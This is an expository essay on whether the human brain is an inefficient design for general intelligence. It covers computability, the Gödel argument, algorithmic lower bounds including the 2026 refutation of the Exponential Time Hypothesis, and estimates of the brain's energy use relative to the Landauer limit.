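# Is the human brain an inefficient design? Whether much simpler general intelligences exist and could be found by accident

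## The claim and the argument for it

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can, including new ones. The human brain is the only system that everyone agrees has it, but some artificial intelligence researchers think the brain is an inefficient design. (A design here is the architecture and learning rules that a system starts with, not what it later learns.) Evolution built the brain out of slow, noisy cells, under pressures that had little to do with mathematics or engineering, and these researchers conclude that there must be designs that need much less computing power. If they are right, artificial general intelligence (AGI), an artificial system with general intelligence at about the human level or above, may not need the enormous data centres in which companies now train their leading systems. Somebody might even find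 such a design by accident.

The argument runs in four steps.

1. What the brain does when it thinks is computable: a computer with enough time and memory could do it too.
2. The brain is not the cheapest system that could do it.
3. Some of the alternatives are cheaper by orders of magnitude (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten) and simple enough for people to find.
4. Researchers could reach one of these designs without knowing beforehand that they were near.

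So AGI could arrive with little warning and on modest hardware.

Step 2 is a weak claim by itself, since it would be false only if evolution had found the best design available, which is very unlikely. Most of the dispute is about step 3, which claims both that some design is far more efficient than the brain and that people could find it. The first could be true without the second, because a very efficient mind might depend on millions of finely tuned details that no research group would ever find. Step 4 is about what researchers know, and a design's efficiency doesn't settle that either. Researchers could reach a simple, efficient design after ten years of steadily better prototypes, in which case hardly anyone would be surprised.

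### Counting the cost

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is how many a computer does each second.

Running compute is the FLOP/s that a finished system needs to think at a given speed. Suppose a design needs 10^15 FLOP/s to think as fast as a person. A computer with 10^14 FLOP/s could still run it at a tenth of human speed, if it had enough memory. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the system by learning, and it can be vastly larger. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a large language model, a neural network trained mainly to predict text. *Foom & Doom 1*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), cites a figure from the research group Epoch of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's training, and compares it with how little a better design might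 need. The 10^14 FLOP/s computer would need more than six thousand years to do that much arithmetic.

A system might run on a home computer but need a data centre to train. For a small group to produce AGI from scratch, the "modest hardware" in the conclusion must therefore be enough for training as well as for running the system.

### Four meanings of "inefficient"

People who call the brain inefficient may have any of four things in mind.

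The most familiar kind of inefficiency is wasted energy. A filament bulb, for example, uses several times as much electricity as an LED to light the same room. The brain seems efficient compared with present-day machines. It runs on roughly 20 watts, and Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI. Whether the brain is also efficient compared with the least energy that physics allows is disputed.

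Running compute is a different quantity. One person looks up a name in a phone book of a million names by reading from the first page. Another opens the book in the middle, sees which half the name must be in, and keeps halving. Both find the name, but the first may read hundreds of thousands of entries and the second about twenty. This difference in compute is close to what *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), calls algorithmic efficiency, the amount of compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. The study applies the term to training as well as running.

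Efficiency can also mean needing little experience to learn something, which is usually called data efficiency. A learner driver who passes the test after twenty lessons is more data-efficient than one who needs two hundred. People are much more data-efficient than language models. The engineer Jacob Cannell roughly estimates that GPT-4 may have trained on as much data as a thousand human lifetimes would supply (Cannell 2023, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*).

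The last is description length, the number of bits it takes to write the design down. Two designs can produce the same result even if one is much longer than the other. Whatever the brain starts life with has to fit in the human genome, and Byrnes takes this as a sign that the underlying design can't be very complicated.

A brain could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, "try every combination in order" is about as short as instructions for opening a lock can be, but following them may take ten thousand tries on a lock with four dials. Other measures also trade off, such as speed and energy use. Cannell (2022) argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is a million times slower than a digital computer but uses close to the physical minimum of energy for the work it does, and that its slowness helps it save energy.

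Running compute matters most to the four-step argument, closely followed by training compute. Description length becomes relevant at "simple enough for people to find". Energy is easy to include by mistake. A brain might waste energy on every signal and still send the fewest signals any possible mind could manage with, in which case better engineering would reduce its energy use but not its computation.

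The best-known case for step 2 draws on both computation and energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, set it out in an imaginary dialogue (Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*). He claims that someone who really understood the problem could build a mind as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. One of his reasons concerns tasks whose steps must be done in order. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to rely on huge numbers of neurons working side by side. A fast chip can imitate this by doing the jobs in turn. But slow neurons can't always imitate a fast chip, because when each step needs the result of the one before, a thousand slow neurons finish no sooner than one. So some tasks must be very hard for a brain but easy for a chip.

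That seems right, but it shows only that some tasks take fewer resources on a chip than in a brain. It doesn't show how much of general intelligence consists of such tasks, and Yudkowsky offers no estimate.

Yudkowsky's other reason is that biology tends to be wasteful, especially in features that evolved recently. He estimates that the brain's computation uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum of energy. Neurons are far older than the "software" for general intelligence that runs on them, so if evolution has left even neurons this inefficient, he sees little reason to expect the software to be better. This is a loose inference from energy to computation. Yudkowsky says that the brain's software is less than 1 per cent efficient, which would mean a saving of more than two orders of magnitude, but there is no calculation behind the figure. Cannell also rejects the energy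 estimate.

### Turing and McCarthy

The idea that human-level thinking might need surprisingly little machinery is as old as artificial intelligence research. Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then guessed how much storage a machine would need to play it well. Estimates of the brain's capacity at the time ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Turing favoured the lower estimates and thought that most of the capacity was used to store visual impressions. He would have been surprised if the game took more than 10^9 bits, "at any rate against a blind man". That is a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain, a millionth of the highest, and about half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to contain.

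Turing thought machines were already fast enough. Their parts worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells, though this compares one part with one cell and leaves out that a brain has tens of billions of cells working together. He thought the remaining problem was mainly programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate might write the whole program in fifty years, which comes to roughly 10^9 digits.

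Turing added that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. His guess of 10^9 bits was for the storage of a finished adult mind, most of which would be learned. The notebook comparison is a separate guess about the length of the design, for which he gave no number.

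Turing's guess about storage has held up fairly well, at least for undemanding conversation. A forum post, *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, recommends that readers try small language models on their own computers. One of these has about a billion learned numbers, which take up about four bits each when compressed. The total is about 4 × 10^9 bits, within an order of magnitude of his figure. According to the post, models that fit on an ordinary computer seem at least as smart as a ten-year-old in most conversations. This is one person's impression, and the test is lenient, since the model doesn't have to pass for human. A determined interrogator would probably expose such a small model quickly, and being able to chat is not the same as having general intelligence.

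John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, went further than Turing on hardware. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier, about 1977, had been fast enough to be intelligent "if only we knew how to program them". He gave this as a personal opinion, with no calculation, but it followed from his general view that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its designers have failed to understand something. In chess, he argued, people divide a position into parts and think about each, while the programs of the day treated the board as a whole and compensated with thousands or even millions of times as much computation.

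McCarthy also came close to step 4. He wrote that most researchers believed human-level AI needed fundamental new ideas, so nobody could predict when it would come. If the hardware is already good enough and only an idea is missing, hardware progress is little help in predicting the date.

AI has since come much closer to human abilities, using far more computation. Genewein and colleagues find that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. This is weaker evidence against McCarthy than it may seem, because success with heavy computation can't show that heavy computation was necessary. McCarthy would presumably have said that the designers still lacked understanding and were using more hardware to make up for it.

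### Who believes what today

Yudkowsky takes the most extreme position. In a remark quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he says that human ingenuity might eventually get AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, and that a superintelligence could probably get it to run on a 286, a chip from 1982. He is describing what is possible rather than making a forecast, and he allows that people might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close to the 1995 machine.

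Byrnes is often grouped with him and does expect AGI on very modest hardware, but for different reasons. In 2023 he put the chance that a single high-end gaming PC could run a human-level system at 75%, and he has since argued that about one gaming graphics processor would be enough for training too. Byrnes admires the brain's algorithm. He thinks a better one might save a factor of two or so, by leaving out things like the sense of smell, but he doesn't expect it to save orders of magnitude. In his view, the brain's method already needs little compute, and today's language models are the wasteful design. His argument reaches the same conclusion without claiming that something needing far less compute than the brain exists. It requires only that the brain's own computation be modest by the standards of modern chips, and that someone figure out how the brain does it.

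Cannell thinks the brain is near the limits of what physics allows, especially in energy efficiency, and draws the opposite conclusion to Yudkowsky's. If the brain is already that efficient, there is little room for a sudden leap beyond it. He expects AGI to take about as much training compute as GPT-4 did.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there is room for improvement. In a 2018 interview that Byrnes also quotes, he called it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for doing science, would beat human scientists badly. But he doubts that a much better kind of AI would come as a surprise. If one were within reach, he would expect people to have been building worse versions of it for years and making money from them. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argues similarly in a reply to Byrnes's 2025 essay that a weak version of any new method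 should come before the efficient one, probably on a very large cluster of computers and perhaps in combination with language models. He expects that someone would use such a version to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor.

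## Whether the brain's work is computable, and what follows if it is

A task is computable if some fixed set of instructions, followed mechanically, always gets it done. Long division is an example, since a child can get the right answer by following the rules without knowing why they work. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. It would be very slow, but given enough time it could do anything that a modern computer can. The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can also carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by rule with pencil and paper. Nobody can prove this, because "by rule" is an informal idea. But logicians have proposed several precise definitions of it, and they all cover the same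 tasks.

Some tasks are not computable. The best-known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing's argument starts by supposing that someone had a checker that always got this right. They could use it to build another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. If Contrary were given its own text, it would stop if and only if it ran forever. That is impossible, so there can't be such a checker.

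The Church-Turing thesis is about people following rules, and a brain might not work that way. So Step 1 of the argument, that what the brain does when it thinks is computable, usually rests on a stronger, physical version of the thesis: a computer can simulate any physical process to any required accuracy. The main evidence is that, as far as anyone knows, physicists can work out the consequences of the known laws of physics by computer, though this sometimes takes an enormous amount of computation. For some quantum systems, the work required by the best known methods on an ordinary computer roughly doubles with each added particle.

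A simulated brain would soon be thinking different things from the original, because tiny errors would grow, as they do in weather forecasts. That doesn't matter for step 1, because the simulation only has to think as well as a brain does, which is easier than predicting what one particular brain will think next. Real brains are noisy too, so the same brain put in the same situation twice would probably not do exactly the same thing.

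In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sees no reason why a computer couldn't simulate the brain, "neuron-by-neuron if necessary". Some philosophers and scientists disagree, and their best-known argument comes from mathematical logic.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas published the argument in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can apply. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to take any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and write a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". A consistent system can't prove its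 own Gödel sentence, and since that is what the sentence states, the sentence is true.

Lucas and Penrose reason roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that some computer program could produce every truth of arithmetic that a human mathematician could ever establish, and nothing else.
2. The program's output is then the set of theorems of some formal system. Call the system F.
3. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
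4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The same reasoning applies to every program, so no program can match the mathematician.

The standard reply is that the mathematician can't do what the fourth line requires. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to describe everything the mathematician could establish, and nobody knows that people reason consistently. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a few laws that seemed evident to him, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction.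 A program that matched a human mathematician would also presumably be very long, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it was consistent.

Turing had made a similar point in 1950. He wrote that mathematicians had proved that every machine has limits, but that nobody had proved that people don't.

Lucas answered that people aren't inconsistent in the damaging sense, because they take something back when they notice a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. That is true, but a program can do this too. Its assertions would then change over time, so they wouldn't be the fixed list of theorems that the second line requires. Penrose preferred to treat mistakes as slips that mathematicians can correct, and to apply the argument to what they would accept on careful reflection. Mathematicians would still need to know that this corrected reasoning is consistent.

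Even if the Gödel argument worked, machines could still do nearly all of mathematics, because each program has to miss only some truths, such as its own Gödel sentence. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch describe how AI models that once could not fill in the details of a human proof now find proofs themselves. Their examples include a computer-checked proof of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars. It is hard to name a practical skill that the Gödel argument would rule out for machines.

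### Whether the brain is too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible because the brain is a complex system. They call it complex partly because its behaviour depends on more than its last few states and because averaging over time or space loses information about it. In their view, no mathematical model can predict such a system accurately. They also hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to build software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, which would need exactly such a model. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, breaks their argument into steps and replies to it.

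Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith show only that nobody knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, when they need to show that no such method can exist. They mention the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but Turing proved that result by deriving a contradiction, and they don't derive one. When they consider whether some future branch of mathematics might do better, they appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled this out. Rapaport also points out that a textbook they cite on complex systems describes such systems as "algorithmic".

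Rapaport also rejects the claim about emulation. An AGI has to reach the range of human ability, but it could do so without copying how any human brain works. It doesn't need perfect predictions either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable. People get by on incomplete models of the world, and Rapaport suggests that a mind may have to leave most things out of its model to act at all.

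Landgrebe and Smith say that any approximation of a complex system will drift away from reality exponentially fast. This is true of many such systems, but it is only an objection to forecasting exactly what they will do. Engineers can't predict where each eddy behind a wing will go, but they can still simulate air that behaves like real air.

They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to reply appropriately in any given conversation, but Rapaport noted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already replied appropriately.

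Even if some of the brain is too complicated for anyone to understand in detail, people may still be able to write code that does the same job. Byrnes's *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* gives the example of about thirty neurons in a lobster that produce the rhythm that works its stomach. Neuroscientists have a wiring diagram of these neurons and have studied them for decades, but they still can't fully explain how the circuit works, according to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes. (He hadn't checked the original research.) Yet a programmer could produce the same regular rhythm with one line of code. Byrnes thinks people can work out what any useful circuit in the brain does and why that is useful, and then write ordinary code that does the same thing. He is most confident of this for the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and much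 less so for the areas that he thinks control instincts.

"A regular rhythm" completely describes the job in the lobster example, but nobody has such a description for the neocortex, which weakens the comparison. The example still shows that a mechanism can be far more complicated than the job it does, so our inability to model the brain doesn't imply that no computer could do what the brain does.

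None of these arguments gives much reason to doubt step 1. (The claim that learning human-like behaviour is intractable is a separate objection, about whether anyone could find the right program.)

### A ceiling on the cost

If step 1 is right and the brain's work is computable, step 2 is that some other system could do it with less running compute. Step 1 does little to support step 2, because a task can be computable however many resources it needs. For example, a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation of up to 1,000 characters would make conversation of that length computable. Using only 26 letters and a space, the table would need about 10^1431 entries, and there are only around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Step 2 is entirely about efficiency, and Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues against treating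 efficiency as a mere practical detail once we know that something is computable.

If a computer can simulate a brain neuron by neuron, then the most efficient program that thinks as well as a person needs no more computation than that simulation does. The simulation wouldn't establish the minimum, which might be almost as much or a billionth as much.

There is good reason to think this ceiling is far too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes compares two ways to multiply two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, which takes a few ticks of its clock. Or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, as the chip multiplies them. The simulation takes orders of magnitude longer, because the laptop has to track how thousands of transistors and wires affect each other. Byrnes thinks a neuron-by-neuron simulation of the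 brain would be wasteful in the same way. He guesses that programming the brain's learning methods directly would take about 100 times less computation, though he says he has no justification for the number.

Imitating a computer perfectly can take far more computation than imitating it well enough to be useful. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz (3 million clock ticks a second). Byrnes cites a 2011 article about a programmer who wanted to imitate the console perfectly in software and struggled to get the games to run at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz PC. In the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs had played the same games well enough, with small errors and some patches for particular games. Perfect imitation therefore took over a hundred times the clock speed, though clock speed is only a rough measure of computation.

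These comparisons don't support step 2, which requires that a better method than the brain's exist. In both cases, the saving comes from not simulating the original hardware in detail, and it would be there even if the pocket calculator used an excellent method of multiplication and the games were very well programmed. Likewise, a program that needed a hundredth of the computation of a neuron-by-neuron simulation might be running the brain's own method without the overhead of simulating neurons. Byrnes believes something close to this.

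### How far methods can improve

People can use a wasteful method for a long time without noticing. The multiplication method taught in school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers takes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 single-digit multiplications. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured at a seminar in Moscow that no method could do fundamentally better. People had been multiplying for thousands of years, and he thought somebody would have found a faster way by then. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found one within a week.

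Multiplying 23 by 45 with the school method takes four small products: 2 × 4, 2 × 5, 3 × 4 and 3 × 5. Karatsuba's method takes three: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 5 = 15 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) = 45. Subtracting 8 and 15 from 45 leaves 22, which is the sum of 2 × 5 and 3 × 4. The answer is 800 + 220 + 15 = 1,035.

With longer numbers, the same trick works on halves instead of digits. It turns one multiplication of 1,024-digit numbers into three multiplications of 512-digit numbers, each of those into three of 256 digits, and so on. After ten rounds of halving, only single digits are left, and there are 3^10 = 59,049 multiplications to do, about an eighteenth as many as at school. (The method needs extra additions, so it isn't worth using on short numbers.)

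Sorting is different because it requires a minimum number of comparisons. Suppose someone has ten objects of different weights and a balance that shows which of two is heavier. The objects could be in any of 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. Each weighing has two possible results, so 21 weighings can distinguish at most 2^21 = 2,097,152 orders. That's too few, so no method can guarantee to sort ten objects in fewer than 22 weighings. Liu (2021) gives the general form of this proof in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*.

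Even that floor depends on which operations the method is allowed to use. A teacher can sort exam papers by mark without comparing any two of them, by putting each one on a pile for its mark. If silicon chips have useful basic operations that neurons lack, a floor for neurons might not apply to chips.

Floors this informative are rare. Liu looked up the best proven floors for 113 problems from computer science textbooks, and more than half the problems had only a trivial one, usually that a program must at least read its input. She judged that 64% of the problems already had an algorithm as good as any could be, leaving aside constant factors, but she notes that textbook problems have been studied unusually thoroughly. About 15% of the floors are conditional, meaning they hold only if some unproven assumption is true.

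Researchers rely on assumptions about the minimum number of steps a problem requires because proofs are so hard to find. One such problem is deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. When the minimum for this problem became a standard conjecture, the best known method took about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and most researchers came to believe that nothing much faster exists. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, explain that researchers believe this because many people have tried to find a faster method and failed, though they say these failures are not mathematical evidence. Kolmogorov had relied on much the same evidence.

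### An assumed floor that fell

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the most important of these assumptions. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which can be pictured as n switches and a list of conditions. Each condition gives positions for three switches, such as "switch 4 on, or switch 9 off, or switch 17 on", and is met if at least one of the three is in the position given. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts, so each new switch doubles the work. Better methods reduce this to 2^(cn), where c is less than 1. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that c cannot fall below some fixed number greater than zero.

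In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow and Gasarch thought it unlikely that anyone would soon disprove assumptions of this kind, including a stronger version of the hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published refutations that their AI models had found. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its algorithm can also count all the settings that work. Here 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any c > 0 it is less than cn once n is large enough. Researchers soon found simpler versions, including an elementary refutation that Cook reported a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

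AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis in public, felt vindicated, while Paturi was surprised. Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, and some well-known lower bounds are now unsupported. One concerned finding the fewest single-letter edits that turn one text into another. Liu had considered the standard method for this optimal, based on the stronger hypothesis, which has also been disproved. The method may still be the best possible, but nobody has a proof of that any more.

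The new algorithm has little practical effect because it helps only on very large inputs. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's version as a constant times n × log log n / √(log n). If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for 65,536 switches is exactly n, which is no better than trying every setting. It falls to half of n only at about 10^77 switches. The real constant may be different, but either way the improvement grows extremely slowly as switches are added. Fortnow expects no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

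The result also leaves open the bigger question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. The new algorithm's running time still grows far faster than any fixed power of n, and as Fortnow and Gasarch note, the algorithm gives nothing new for other famous NP problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Nobody has shown that thinking like a person requires solving the hardest cases of 3-SAT, so we can't learn much directly about the brain from either the old hypothesis or its failure.

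It has also become easier to prove that a problem can't be solved in fewer than a certain number of steps. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, which is most of the work in running a neural network, takes about n³ steps by the obvious method. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. Fortnow and Gasarch's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists the small improvements that lowered the exponent to 2.3712 by August 2026. OpenAI used AI to lower it to 2.25 in October, and the next month to prove that 2.25 is the best possible for arithmetic circuits, the standard way of describing such calculations. That possibility had never occurred to Gasarch (*Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026)).

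### What this leaves for the brain

Nobody has proved a comparable floor for general intelligence. It isn't clear how to state one, because "the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can do" lacks the exact definition that multiplication and sorting have. The few suggested floors are of the "must read its input" kind. For example, one critic whom Byrnes mentions objected to Yudkowsky's remark about running AGI on a 286, arguing that processing live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is already more than that chip could manage. Byrnes finds this plausible. But blind people have general intelligence too, so general intelligence doesn't require processing live video.

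Nobody has a useful lower bound on the computation that general intelligence requires, so we can't measure how close the brain comes to the most efficient design. Researchers did have such a bound for a route-planning problem. *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (Eurasia Review, 2026) describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long, that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within a hundredth of one per cent of the shortest possible. Proving that it was the shortest took them until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer. Step 1 permits step 2, because a computer doesn't have to use the brain's method. To establish step 2, someone would need to find a more efficient method, or give some other reason to think that evolution missed one.

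## How much energy the brain uses compared with the physical minimum

Yudkowsky's possible reason is that evolution built the brain out of parts that waste energy. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy, and closer to 50% in infants. An organ can use a lot of energy without wasting it, though, so we need to know how little energy the same work could take.

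### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a box holds a single gas molecule and has a removable partition down the middle. The molecule stands for 0 if it is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. Erasing this bit means setting the box to 0 whatever it held before. One way is to remove the partition and slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

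Pushing the piston takes work because the molecule keeps hitting it. In a volume V at temperature T (measured from absolute zero), one molecule exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree. Adding up the pressure times each small decrease in volume as the volume halves gives the total work, kT ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The molecule is no hotter at the end than at the start, so all of that energy has left the box as heat.

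No cleverer method can release less heat on average. Erasure reduces the box's possible states from two to one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall under the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the box loses, which takes at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum is the Landauer limit. At body temperature, 310 degrees above absolute zero, it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Johnston (2012) reports in *Wiping data will cost you energy* that physicists first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012, using a tiny bead that flipped between two positions in a laser trap.

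The brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, would be enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second at the minimum energy per bit. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses, and a common estimate is that the brain's synapses together handle between 10^14 and 10^15 signals a second. Each signal therefore uses between 7 million and 70 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

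A separate estimate gives a similar result. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that one synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP, the fuel of cells, every second. One ATP molecule supplies enough energy for roughly 30 bit erasures at the Landauer limit, so a synapse that handles about one signal a second uses enough energy in that time for 5 to 8 million erasures.

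Yudkowsky's figure is lower, at half a million times the minimum. The two figures would agree if handling one signal counted as 14 to 140 erasures instead of one. In the passage that *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* attacks, he blames the waste on ions, the charged atoms that carry a neuron's signals. A neuron has to pump thousands of them in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the protein that makes ATP, which may be close to 100% efficient. But ATP synthase is more than 1.5 billion years old and all of metabolism depends on it, so it has evolved for far longer and under much stronger selection for efficiency.

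### Cannell's higher minimum

Cannell thinks the calculation is wrong to compare a synapse with the Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit when speed and reliability don't matter. A synapse does much more than that. *Brain Efficiency* calculates a more realistic minimum, starting with the energy needed for a bit that is reliable enough for a computer to use.

Heat keeps small objects jiggling, so a bit will flip by accident unless enough energy holds it in place. The Landauer limit is a little under 0.02 electronvolts (eV), a unit for very small energies. Cannell calculates that a device using 0.02 eV per bit gets the bit wrong 49% of the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate is 1%, and at 1 eV errors almost never happen. A reliable bit therefore takes around 50 times the Landauer limit.

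Each synapse has a strength, which learning can change, and in effect it multiplies an incoming signal by that strength. The number of ions that flow represents the result in analogue form. Because the flow is noisy, a number that averages N typically varies by about √N, so it can represent only about √N distinguishable levels. To distinguish 256 levels (8 bits of precision), a synapse needs roughly 256 × 256 = 65,536 ions. Cannell's formula gives about 100,000, at just under 0.1 eV each. For the whole brain, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

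The choice of 8 bits matters a lot because each extra bit of precision takes four times as many ions. Cannell bases this choice on artificial neural networks, which seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn, and on measurements of hippocampal synapses, which average about 5 bits. He grants that most synapses are considerably less precise than 8 bits but argues that the precise ones use most of the energy.

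Moving signals also takes energy. Cannell treats a wire or nerve fibre as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each tile uses energy to copy the bit to the next. A millimetre contains a million tiles, so moving one bit that far should take between 10 and 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), depending on how reliable the signal has to be. The wires in real chips use about that much, which Cannell takes as confirmation. For all the brain's fibres together, he estimates another 0.1 to 1 watt.

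Cannell estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts, and concludes that this is within about a factor of ten of the minimum for its size. A smaller brain could use less energy because its fibres would be shorter, but Cannell argues that it would overheat. He calculates that a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would reach about 1,180 K (about 900°C). His formula assumes that heat escapes only by radiation, but one critic pointed out that blood carries the brain's heat away. Engineers could cool a small artificial brain with something much colder than blood. Cannell replied that a coolant can absorb only a limited amount of heat as it flows past, and that shrinking a brain reduces its surface faster than it shortens the wiring.

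### The rebuttal and the prize

The most direct criticism came from the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). DaemonicSigil accepts that holding a bit securely may take 1 eV, but argues that a computer can in principle recover nearly all of that energy when it erases the bit. Only the amount of energy set by the Landauer limit has to be lost as heat, even if the erasure is very reliable.

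Physics also doesn't require multiplication to use a noisy flow of ions. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally requires erasing at most 16 bits, which takes a minimum of about 0.32 eV. Cannell's analogue multiplication uses about 6,000 eV, nearly 20,000 times as much. The minimum energy for erasing a bit doesn't apply to moving one, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

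If these points are right, Cannell's minimum depends on how engineers build computers today and could change with a new invention. Cannell replied that he had always meant his limits for conventional, irreversible computers, a class that includes every chip on sale and every brain. These lose all of a bit's energy when they erase it. A reversible computer would keep enough information at each step to run that step backwards, so it could avoid most erasures. The physicist Charles Bennett began studying how to do this in 1973, according to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, but nobody has made it practical. Cannell thinks such machines would be large or slow and very sensitive to noise.

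Another commenter complained that Cannell often left out the qualification, and that "near the thermodynamic limits for computation" sounds much stronger than "near the limits unless someone makes reversible computing work". Cannell agreed and said he should at least write "limits for conventional computation". He didn't think the qualification weakened his case against Yudkowsky, who fears an AI that quickly improves itself on ordinary hardware. It doesn't weaken the four-step argument either, since the modest hardware in its conclusion is also conventional.

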